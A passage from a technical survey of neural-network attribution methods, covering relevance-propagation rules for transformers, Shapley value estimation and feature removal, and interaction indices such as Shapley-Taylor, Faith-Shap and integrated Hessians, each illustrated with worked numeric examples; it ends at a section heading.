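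Each step backward under the z⁺-rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices maps every starting vector to nearly the same direction. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, it is split 60 to 40 after one step and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If it starts at the second, the split after three steps is 49.6 to 50.4. After enough layers, the starting point affects only the overall scale, which normalizing the map for display removes.

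Sixt and colleagues tested whether relevance converges toward a single direction by sending random relevance backward from a late layer. Of the methods they tested that modify the backward pass, all except the 0-rule and DeepLIFT converged. The αβ-rule converged with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 as well. DeepLIFT does not converge because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and it converged when the researchers removed that mixing.

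LRP users already had a partial remedy, using the 0-rule in the last layers and the αβ-rule in the earlier ones. Sixt and colleagues found that this restored only coarse differences between image regions in VGG-16, and that the convergence remained in ResNet-50, another image classifier. Subtracting the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class increased the differences between classes but did not remove the convergence.

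In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended LRP, which several of them had helped to develop. They noted that a map of pure noise scores very well on randomization tests, because noise never resembles an earlier map. They also argued that a good map should stay partly the same after randomization. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the patch stays irrelevant however the higher layers change. In ResNet-34, even the output logits stayed correlated with the original ones after they randomized one layer. On tests that covered parts of the image, several LRP variants clearly outperformed gradients, gradient×input and integrated gradients.

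The reply weakens the case for using randomization to rank methods. But it does not explain why maps for a cat and a dog should be nearly identical, and the demonstration in which image structure survived used the γ-rule and the 0-rule instead of the z⁺-rule. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer an explanation for both findings in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. These rules filter out negative terms, which makes their maps resemble the input even in a network with random weights. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps show which input information the model uses and are not scores for the inputs. If they are right, the z⁺-rule may still locate an object but does not divide a logit among the inputs.

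The convergence proof does not apply to rules that keep negative contributions, such as the ε-rule that Achtibat and colleagues use for the linear layers of language models.

### Rules for transformers

These rules were not designed for two operations in transformers. The first is normalization, which divides a token's activations by a measure of their overall size. Doubling every activation leaves the result almost unchanged, so the products of each activation and its slope sum to nearly zero. Achtibat and colleagues calculate that a direct linear approximation loses over 99% of the relevance at each normalization.

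*XAI for Transformers* (2022) solves this by holding the divisor constant during the backward pass. Each activation then receives all the relevance of its normalized value. But the rule ignores how the activations affect one another through the divisor. Suppose a token has activations 3 and 4, and normalization divides them by their root mean square, which is about 3.54. The 3 becomes 0.85, and the rule credits that value to the 3 alone, although setting the 4 to zero would raise it to 1.41.

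The second operation is attention, in which a head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it may read from. It compares the query with each key, applies softmax to get attention weights, and sums the tokens' value vectors, weighted accordingly. The attention weights and the values both depend on the input, so gradient×input counts their product twice.

*XAI for Transformers* also holds the attention weights constant, so all relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys. In Liang and colleagues' prompt about William Shakespeare and William Walton, the phrase "the author of the play" might determine which name a head attends to. Under this rule, the name would receive all of that head's relevance, and the phrase would receive none for its effect on the attention weights.

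In AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues divide a product's relevance equally among its factors, so the attention weight gets one half and the value the other. For a single product and a baseline of zero, this half rule matches the Shapley values. The attention weight's half then passes back through softmax to the queries and keys:

R_i = x_i · (R′_i − s_i · Σ_j R′_j),

where x_i is an input to softmax, s_i the corresponding output and R′_i that output's relevance. This step does not fully conserve relevance. If a head attends equally to all tokens and their attention weights have equal relevance, the bracket is zero and nothing reaches the queries or keys. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the lost relevance belongs to a hidden constant, because softmax gives equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

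*HiLRP* (2026) measured the loss in image transformers. The version with the softmax step kept 0.29 of the relevance, while the version that held attention constant kept 0.82. In one model, the softmax version located objects better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. *Revisiting LRP* finds that relevance is also lost because earlier transformer rules assign none to the signals that encode token positions.

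Many newer language models also multiply activations outside their attention layers, using one set to gate another. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies the half rule to these gates but holds attention constant. It uses the resulting coefficients to estimate the effects of internal units.

These rules are easy to implement as a modified gradient×input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) replaces a product with the sum of two halves, one of which is treated as a constant when gradients are computed. This leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient with respect to each factor.

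### Which attention rule works better

Achtibat and colleagues compared the rules by removing tokens in order of relevance, once from the most relevant and once from the least, and measuring the gap between the two curves. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with Llama 2, AttnLRP scored 10.93, holding attention constant scored 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient×input 0.18. For an image transformer, the rule for the linear layers mattered much more than the rule for attention. With attention held constant, switching the linear layers from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the γ-rule scored 6.19.

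*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores with the effect of removing each token alone and reached a different ranking. For the language model BERT on short movie-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 with attention held constant and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full reviews, the two were nearly equal at 0.26 and 0.25. The paper attributes much of the difference to the softmax step, because a linear approximation can miss the large change when a token is removed. But removing single tokens is ablation, so a method that counts each joint effect only once should not be expected to match it exactly.

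Arras and colleagues tested attribution methods on subject-verb agreement. They explained the margin between the singular and plural forms of a verb and counted a method as successful if the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. In the smaller of two Llama 3.2 models, AttnLRP succeeded in 88% of cases and holding attention constant succeeded in 69%. In GPT-2 small, holding attention constant was slightly better than AttnLRP, at 74% against 71%, and a related method called ALTI-Logit reached 87%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between models. On GPT-2 small, gradient×input succeeded in 26% of cases, no better than random scores. The LRP rules clearly improve on gradient×input in these tests, but the results do not show that one attention rule is best for all models.

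### One function, several scores

In the running example, f = x1 + x1·x2², the 0-rule first divides the output of 20 into 2 for the term x1 and 18 for the product. Under the half rule, the next step depends on the order of multiplication:

- Computed as x1·(x2·x2), the product gives 9 to x1 and 9 to x2·x2, all of which reaches x2. The scores are 2 + 9 = 11 for x1 and 9 for x2.
- Computed as (x1·x2)·x2, it gives 9 to x1·x2 and 9 to the last x2. The first 9 then splits into 4.5 and 4.5. The scores are 6.5 for x1 and 13.5 for x2.

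When one factor is held constant, the scores depend on which one it is. If x1 is the attention weight, which is held constant, and x2² is the value, x1 keeps only its 2 and x2 gets 18. If the roles are reversed, x1 gets 20 and x2 gets 0.

The function is the same in every case, so these scores violate implementation invariance. You et al. used the product x1·x2·x3 to prove that AttnLRP's product rule violates it, and tested this on two small attention networks without softmax. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their queries, keys and values in different orders. Integrated gradients scores agreed perfectly between the two networks, while AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79. Standard transformers don't allow this reordering, because they apply softmax between the two multiplications.

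Defenders of LRP can reply that they want to explain the implementation. Two networks may reach the same answer through different steps, so someone studying those steps should expect different scores. This argument is convincing for hidden units, which exist only in a particular implementation. For instance, Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find a neuron in the language model Phi-1.5 that responds to text about cold. After they switched it off and amplified a neuron related to sweets, the model continued "Ice bears live in the" with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

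The reply is weaker for input scores. If x1·x2 is an activation that other parts of the network also use, the order of multiplication is a real feature of the model. But if the order is only an implementation detail of the software that runs the network, changing it doesn't affect anything about the model that a user would want explained.

You et al. suggest merging several operations into one block before applying a rule, as earlier researchers did for normalization layers in image classifiers. Achtibat et al.'s rule for a product of N factors gives each factor 1/N of the relevance. Treating x1·x2·x2 as a single block therefore gives each factor a relevance of 6, so the scores are 8 for x1 and 12 for x2, the same as with integrated gradients. The order of multiplication no longer matters, but the analyst must still decide which operations to merge, and merging only x2·x2 again gives 11 for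 x1 and 9 for x2.

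## Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. In attribution, the members are the units and the amount to divide is f(N) − f(∅). Shapley values depend only on the target's value for each subset of units, so they stay the same when a network multiplies the same numbers in a different order, whereas LRP scores can change.

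### Four axioms and one rule

The case for Shapley values is that only one rule meets four fairness conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to f(N) − f(∅).
- **Symmetry:** two units get equal scores if they always change the target by the same amount when added to a subset that contains neither.
- **Dummy player:** a unit that never changes the target, whichever subset it joins, scores 0.
- **Additivity:** if the target is the sum of two functions, each unit's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

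Dividends make the proof short. Apart from the constant f(∅), any target is a sum of simple functions, one for each set T, that equal D(T) when all of T is present and 0 otherwise. For one such function, units outside T never change anything, so they score 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they score the same. Their scores must total D(T), so each member gets D(T)/|T|. By additivity, the score for the whole target is

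φ_i = Σ D(T)/|T|, summed over every set T that contains i.

The Shapley value therefore splits each dividend equally among its members. In the running example, x1 gets 2 + 18/2 = 11 and x2 gets 0 + 18/2 = 9.

We get the same scores by switching the units on one at a time, recording how much each adds, and averaging over all orders:

| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 2 | 18 |
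| x2 first | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 11 | 9 |

The two calculations agree because a dividend appears only when the last member of its set arrives, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last. Grouping the orders by the set S of units that come before i gives the usual formula for n units:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)), summed over every S without i.

The factor in square brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the units in S precede i. Neuron Shapley extends this average to neurons, Shapley interaction indices extend it to groups of units, and vector-valued Shapley values extend it to several outputs at once.

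Integrated gradients gives 8 and 12 here, although it satisfies versions of the same axioms. The proof applies only to methods whose scores depend solely on the target's values with each unit fully on or off, and integrated gradients also uses the values in between.

### When an equal split is natural

An equal split is easiest to defend when each unit is either present or absent and the joint effect needs all of them. In the study-room example, the desk, lamp and book together add 2 to the score. Nothing in the function makes one object more responsible for that 2 than another, so each gets 2/3. For numerical inputs, equal splitting also has the advantage that the Shapley values stay at 11 and 9 when x2 is recorded as its square, while the integrated gradients scores change from 8 and 12 to 11 and 9.

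Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, tested whether people divide credit this way. They told 52 people about three men who together earned $5 because the best of them had answered five questions correctly. The second man had answered four and the third none. The first man adds $5 if he comes before the second and $1 if he comes after, so his Shapley value is $3. The second man's is $2 and the third's is $0. Participants' answers were much closer to the Shapley values than to DeepLIFT's scores. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give the first man all $5.

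The equal split is less natural when the units are amounts of the same thing. Suppose the output is max(0, x1 + x2 − 3), the amount by which a total dose exceeds a safe limit, and the doses are 1 and 3. Neither dose exceeds the limit alone, so the whole output of 1 is a joint effect and each dose gets 1/2. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists a proportionality axiom, which requires scores to be proportional to the inputs if the function depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. Under this axiom the doses get 1/4 and 3/4, which are also their integrated gradients scores.

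Equal shares also depend on how the input is divided into units. Suppose a first name and a surname produce an effect of 12 together and none separately. Each name gets 6. If the surname is two tokens and the effect requires all three tokens, each token gets 4, so the surname's total rises to 8. The Owen value, which Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) mention in their survey *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, avoids this by dividing credit among groups first and then within each group.

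### KernelSHAP and sampling

Lundberg and Lee popularized Shapley values for machine learning under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They argued for Shapley values using a condition called consistency, which requires that a unit's score not fall if the model changes so that the unit adds at least as much to every subset as before. They showed that any other method that assigns one number per unit violates consistency or completeness.

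Exact calculation takes 2ⁿ subsets in general, although for decision trees an algorithm called TreeSHAP is both exact and fast. For other models, Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, which turns the problem into a regression. It runs the model on a sample of subsets and then looks for scores such that, for each subset, the scores of the units present sum to roughly the change in the target. A subset of s units has the weight

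(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The scores must also sum exactly to f(N) − f(∅). If the sample includes every subset, the best fit is exactly the Shapley values. In the running example, only {x1} and {x2} remain to fit, with values 2 and 0 and equal weights. Minimizing (φ1 − 2)² + (φ2 − 0)² subject to φ1 + φ2 = 20 gives 11 and 9.

Permutation sampling instead draws random orders and averages what each unit adds. One order takes about n runs and yields a score for every unit. These scores always sum to the correct total, but those from a single order may be far from the Shapley values, as with the 2 and 18 above.

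Both methods improve if they evaluate each subset together with its complement, the set of all other units. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because Shapley values depend only on the differences f(S) − f(complement of S), and pairing removes everything else from the regression. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that pairing cut their estimator's error roughly fourfold or more at every sample size they tried.

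That estimator, Leverage SHAP, draws all subset sizes equally often, whereas KernelSHAP favors very small and very large subsets. On NHANES, a health survey with 79 features, Musco and Witter allowed each estimator ten subsets per feature. The typical error was about 20% of the length of the true score vector for basic KernelSHAP, 6% for the optimized version in the SHAP software library and 5% for Leverage SHAP.

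They also proved that on the order of n log n subsets are enough for Leverage SHAP to fit the regression almost as well as the true Shapley values do. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) studies the error in the scores themselves. It shows that on the order of n log⁴ n subsets for KernelSHAP, and n log² n for Leverage SHAP, are enough for a simple formula to describe that error. These results omit constants, so experiments are a better guide to how many runs to plan for.

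Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators using roughly 100 subsets per unit, or somewhat fewer. The table gives the mean squared error of five of them, in units of 0.00001. Errors are comparable only within a column, because the targets have different scales.

| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 tokens | Vision transformer, 16 patches | NHANES, 79 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 350 |
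| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 62 |
| RegressionMSR (2025) | 3.1 | 1.0 | 24 |
| OddSHAP (2026) | 4.6 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| FFD-RD (2025) | 160 | 53 | – |

RegressionMSR fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled outputs, calculates the trees' Shapley values and corrects for the trees' errors. OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, uses trees only to find the largest interactions, which it then includes in a regression. OddSHAP was the most accurate on NHANES, while RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on the two neural networks.

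FFD-RD assumes that no interaction involves five or more units. It was among the best methods on several tree-based models but worse than permutation sampling on both neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that large interactions remain active in these networks, so estimators that ignore them can be badly wrong.

At 100 subsets per unit, a 300-token prompt needs 30,000 runs for one target. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 for an image of a handwritten digit. *ShaplEIG* (2026) tries to reduce the number of runs by choosing each subset for the information it is expected to provide about the scores. FastSHAP trains a separate network that produces all the scores in one pass. Training this network takes a lot of compute, and the errors in its scores depend on how well it has learned the task.

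### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values within each small component of a network, converts them to multipliers and combines these backward through the layers as DeepLIFT does. This takes roughly one forward and one backward pass for each baseline, without sampling subsets.

Deep SHAP's result has no random error, but it generally differs from the Shapley values of the whole network, and more computation does not remove the difference. For min(p, q) at p = 3 and q = 1 with baseline 0, the Shapley values are 0.5 each. If the network computes the function as p − max(0, p − q), Deep SHAP gives 0 to p and 1 to q, as the Rescale rule does. If it computes −max(−p, −q) with a single max component, Deep SHAP gives the correct 0.5 each. Unlike exact Shapley values, Deep SHAP's result can therefore depend on how the network implements the function. Chen and colleagues still consider Deep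 SHAP useful because it is fast, but they list better estimates for deep networks as an open problem.

### What it means to remove a feature

All these estimators take f(S) as given, but computing it requires a choice about how to remove the units outside S. The simplest choice is to set them to a fixed baseline. Marginal removal replaces the absent features with values from randomly chosen examples and averages the outputs. Conditional removal does the same but draws only from examples that match the features that remain. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal, then approximated it with marginal removal by assuming that the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when that assumption holds.

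An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how much depends on this choice. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1 and ignores x2 entirely. In the data, both features are always equal, and they are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1):

| Removal | Neither known | Only x1 | Only x2 | Both | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
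|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under conditional removal, knowing that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is 1, so x2 gets half the credit. This violates the dummy axiom as users probably understand it, that a feature the model does not use scores 0, but not as Shapley stated it, because x2 does change f(S). Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem does not determine which scores to use, because each way of removing features has its own unique Shapley values.

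Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal on causal grounds. The inputs to a program cause its output, and we can set one input without changing the others. Setting x2 has no effect on this program's output, so x2 should get no credit. Crediting it anyway could matter in an audit. Chen and colleagues describe a model of mortality risk that did not use body mass index, yet body mass index ranked as important under conditional Shapley values because it was correlated with features such as arm circumference. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) also concludes that conditional removal is causally unsound.

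Defenders of conditional removal object that marginal removal runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output on such inputs has little practical relevance. The function x1 still behaves predictably on them, but a trained network could produce almost anything.

The objection is stronger if we compare f = x1 with a second model, g = x2. Both models give the same output for every input that can occur, but marginal removal gives all the credit to x1 in f and to x2 in g. Conditional removal gives each feature 1/4 in both models. Someone who wants to know what information a prediction reflects may prefer conditional removal, especially if x2 is a protected characteristic such as race and x1 is a proxy for it.

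However, conditional scores are much harder to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every feature value of an input is unique in the data, any one feature identifies the whole input, so all features get equal scores whatever the model does. Researchers therefore train additional models to estimate the missing values or the resulting outputs. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for this.

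*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes setting features in the real world instead of in the program. If x2 causes x1 in the example, setting x2 to 1 also sets x1 to 1, and x2 scores 1/4, whereas x2 scores 0 if x1 causes x2. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate such scores efficiently when few features affect the outcome through separate routes, but the analyst must know or assume the causal structure.

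Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the application. They found that one worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. In the example, both are correct, since marginal removal shows that the program does not use x2 and conditional removal shows that x2 carries information about the output. Marginal removal or a fixed baseline is better for explaining what a network computes. Marginal removal multiplies the computation because it averages the output over background examples for every subset of features. Fumagalli and colleagues used 50 such examples for tabular data. For images and text, a fixed baseline takes much less computation, although no baseline is neutral.

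## Scores for pairs and groups of units

Gradients, relevance propagation and Shapley values all give one number per unit, so they cannot show that units act jointly. In the running example, the Shapley values are 11 and 9. A model that adds 11 for x1 and 9 for x2 would have the same scores, but removing x1 would lower its output to 9, not to 0 as in the running example. A fourth approach therefore gives separate interaction scores to pairs or larger groups of units.

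*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. The baseline has both inputs off. When both are on, each has an individual effect of 1, and their dividend is −2. Shapley values split the −2 equally, so each input scores 1 − 1 = 0. Integrated gradients also gives this case the same scores as the baseline. The output is low whether both inputs are on or both are off, but for different reasons, and only a negative score for the pair reveals the difference.

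The same paper compares two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad." DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a small convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. In the convolutional network, most interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

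In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) argue that a sentiment model needs fixing if it has no detectable interaction between a negation and the word it modifies. Their pair scores for a question-answering model showed that the model had matched "percentage" in the question to "percent" in the passage. They also found interactions that would not be expected from grammar. In one movie review, the word "crisp" and the opening word "A" had an interaction equal to 48% of the total change in output, although "A" had almost no effect alone.

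Separate scores also have a theoretical justification. If every set of units can have its own score, no joint effect has to be divided. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that the dividends are then the only scores that satisfy four mild conditions, including completeness and the condition that a set scores 0 if the target stays constant when only that set's units leave their baselines. In the running example, the scores are 2, 0 and 18. But n units have 2ⁿ dividends, so practical methods score only sets of up to k units, where k is called the order. These methods differ in how they treat the dividends of larger sets.

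### Three Shapley indices

The joint effect of two units can depend on which other units are present. If the units in T are present, the joint effect of i and j is

δ_ij(T) = f(T ∪ {i,j}) − f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T ∪ {j}) + f(T).

This is the amount by which the presence of j changes what i adds to the target. When T is empty, it equals the pair's dividend. For a larger set S, the formula becomes an alternating sum:

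δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |W|) · f(T ∪ W), summed over W ⊆ S.

**The Shapley interaction index** measures the average joint effect of S over all contexts:

I(S) = Σ [|T|! · (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] · δ_S(T), summed over every T that contains no unit of S.

The weights come from treating S as one unit, switching all units on in random order and evaluating δ_S at the set of units switched on before S. For a single unit, the index is the Shapley value, so the individual scores sum to the whole change in the target. The pair scores are in addition to that total. In the running example, the scores are 11, 9 and 18, which total 38.

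**The Shapley-Taylor index**, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, restores completeness. It gives each set smaller than k its exact dividend and divides every larger dividend equally among the subsets of size k:

- I(S) = D(S) if |S| < k;
- I(S) = Σ D(T) / C(|T|, k), summed over every T that contains S, if |S| = k.

For k = 1, this is the Shapley value. For k = 2, the individual scores measure each unit's effect alone, and the pair scores contain everything else.

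**Faith-Shap** is the best approximation of the target by scores for small sets. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, choose the scores that minimize

Σ w(T) · (f(T) − Σ I(S))²,

where the outer sum covers all subsets T and the inner sum covers the sets S within T that have at most k units, including the empty set. The weights w are those of KernelSHAP, and the fit must be exact when all units are present and when none are. For k = 2, the solution is

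- I({i,j}) = Σ 6 / [|T|(|T| + 1)] · D(T), summed over every T that contains i and j;
- I({i}) = Σ 2(2 − |T|) / [|T|(|T| + 1)] · D(T), summed over every T that contains i.

With only two units, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both report the dividends, so the running example gives 2, 0 and 18. A function of three units shows how they differ:

x1 + x2 + x3 + 6·x1·x2·x3,

where each unit is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The output is 9 with all three present, 2 with two and 1 with one. In the table, the last two columns add up the scores that apply when only one or two units are present.

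| Index (k = 2) | Each unit | Each pair | Total | One unit present (true value 1) | Two units present (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 3 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. Here the pair scores total 9, although the joint effect is 6. Subtracting each unit's share of the pair scores from its Shapley value restores the correct total, but can make the individual scores negative even though each unit alone raises the output. If the coefficient of the product is c, the corrected individual score is 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6. (Dhamdhere and colleagues give 1 − c/3, which does not follow from their formula.) Faith-Shap gives the same corrected scores in this example, so the objection about signs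 applies to it too.

Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor gives too much weight to the largest sets it scores. In the table, Shapley-Taylor's individual scores are exact, but its prediction for two units is off by 2. Faith-Shap is off by 1 for both one unit and two, so its total squared error over the six partial subsets is 6 instead of 12. Shapley-Taylor is therefore better for showing what each unit does alone, and Faith-Shap is better for predicting what happens when some units are missing.

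Averaging can also hide interactions. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three units are present and 0 otherwise. Two units have a joint effect of +1 if the third is absent and −1 if it is present. These effects average to zero, so the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0. Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0 and assigns 1/3 to each unit, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each unit 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a score of zero unexpected for a function that depends on pairs. Zero is the correct average, but a reader would wrongly conclude from it that the units do not interact.

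Exact calculation is feasible only for small problems. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computed Faith-Shap for 20 features in under 10 seconds, where existing software failed. The algorithm still needs the target's value for every subset of features.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues avoid subsets by using gradients. A unit's integrated gradients score is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to that score to measure how much each other unit contributed to it. For two different units the result is

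IH_ij = (xi − x′i)(xj − x′j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xi∂xj (x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt.

The method is called integrated Hessians because the Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which measure how the slope for one unit changes as another unit changes. The term for a unit with itself, IH_ii, also includes a first-derivative part and serves as the unit's individual term.

In the running example, the integrated gradients score of x1 is x1 + x1·x2²/3, which equals 2 + 6 = 8. Applying the method again to this score divides the 6 in proportion to the exponents of x1 and x2, so x1 gets 2 + 2 = 4 and x2 gets 4. The score of x2 is 2·x1·x2²/3 = 12, and the second application gives 4 of it to x1 and 8 to x2.

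| | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 | Integrated gradients score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of x1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Score of x2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Each row sums to the unit's integrated gradients score, and the whole table sums to 20.

The formula fails for plain ReLU networks. They are piecewise linear, with slopes that jump at creases and are constant elsewhere, so every second derivative is 0 wherever it exists. For example, when both inputs are 1, the neuron max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 1 and the pair's dividend is 1, but the formula gives the pair a score of 0.

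Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus:

(1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)).

This function rounds off the crease and comes closer to the ReLU as β grows. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping, so the second derivative is positive in a narrow region. In the example, the pair's term approaches about 0.17 in each direction as β grows. The network needs no retraining, and its outputs change very little if β is large. But a large β also makes the region narrower, so the calculation needs more points to avoid missing it.

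Second derivatives taken only at the actual input can miss an interaction. In the network that responds to exactly one input, the output is saturated at all four input combinations, so the second derivatives there are 0. The interaction appears only between the baseline and the input.

The main advantage of integrated Hessians is speed when there are many units. When Janizek and colleagues tried to estimate the Shapley interaction index for all pairs of 500 features on 1,000 inputs, they projected that it would take 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples per estimate. Integrated Hessians scaled much better, because graphics processors can compute second derivatives for many pairs in parallel.

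### Leakage into individual terms

In the running example, integrated Hessians gives x2 an individual term of 8, although x2 has no effect alone, and gives x1 an individual term of 4 instead of 2. The individual terms therefore include 10 of the joint effect of 18, leaving only 8 across the pair's two terms.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn trace the leakage to the way the method treats a product of powers. Let P be the value of the product, mi the exponent of unit i and M the sum of the exponents. With a baseline of zero, integrated Hessians assigns

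- (mi² / M²) · P to unit i;
- (2·mi·mj / M²) · P to the pair i and j, counting both directions.

These fractions come from expanding (m1 + m2 + …)² and dividing by M². The expansion always contains a square for each unit, so part of every joint effect goes to the individual terms. For x1·x2², the fractions are 1/9 and 4/9 for the units and 4/9 for the pair, so the units get 2 and 8 and the pair gets 8. Applying Shapley values twice also moves part of the joint effect into the individual terms, giving 4.5 to each unit and 9 to the pair.

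In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) found leakage when they applied integrated Hessians to a 760-parameter transformer they had trained to add and subtract integers. The method gave the minus sign an individual term, even though the sign should have no effect without the number that follows it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose that a joint effect of k or fewer units should count only toward the set that produces it. Their first correction to integrated Hessians assigns each individual effect and pair dividend directly to its own unit or pair, and applies integrated Hessians only to the remainder. This gives the correct 2, 0 and 18 in the running example, but it still adds part of the joint effects of three or more units to the individual terms.

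Their second repair, Sum of Powers, prevents this. Like Shapley-Taylor, it divides a larger joint effect only among subsets of exactly k units, but it takes the exponents into account. If a product contains q units and q is greater than k, each subset S of size k receives the fraction

(sum of the exponents in S) / M · 1 / C(q − 1, k − 1).

For the product x1·x2²·x3 and k = 2, the methods divide the joint effect as follows:

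| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 and x2 | x2 and x3 | x1 and x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired integrated Hessians | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest Sum of Powers or Shapley-Taylor for finding strong interactions of a particular size, and the repaired integrated Hessians for emphasizing interactions of all sizes up to k.

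### How one unit changes another's score

Baniecki and colleagues explain leakage differently. When Integrated Hessians measures how unit j affects unit i's score, it moves both units together, which mixes their effects. They propose keeping unit i present throughout.

Let φ_i(S) be the score that some attribution method gives unit i when only the units in S are present. The meta-attribution from j to i is

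m(j→i) = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · (φ_i(S ∪ {i,j}) − φ_i(S ∪ {i})), summed over every S without i and j.

This is a Shapley value in which the amount divided is i's score instead of the model's output. The individual term, m(i→i), is i's score when all other units are at baseline. If i scores 0 when every unit is at baseline, as is usual, m(i→i) and the contributions from all other units sum to i's original score.

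With two units, m(2→1) is simply the score of x1 with x2 present minus its score with x2 absent. The running example gives:

| Original method | x1 alone | x2 alone | x2→x1 | x1→x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 2 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 56 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 20 |

The individual terms contain no interaction effects. Baniecki and colleagues proved that adding the scores for the two directions gives the Shapley-Taylor score when the original method is Shapley values, and the Sum of Powers score when it is integrated gradients. Meta-attributions also work with other methods, including AttnLRP and maps based on attention weights, as long as the method can score inputs with some units removed.

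An arrow from one unit to another partly reflects how the original method divides joint effects. With Shapley values, the effects in the two directions are always equal. With integrated gradients, x1 affects the score of x2 twice as much as x2 affects the score of x1, but only because integrated gradients divides the 18 in proportion to the exponents. Meta-attributions also inherit the original method's errors, such as the total of 56 for gradient×input.

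### Tests on image-text and language models

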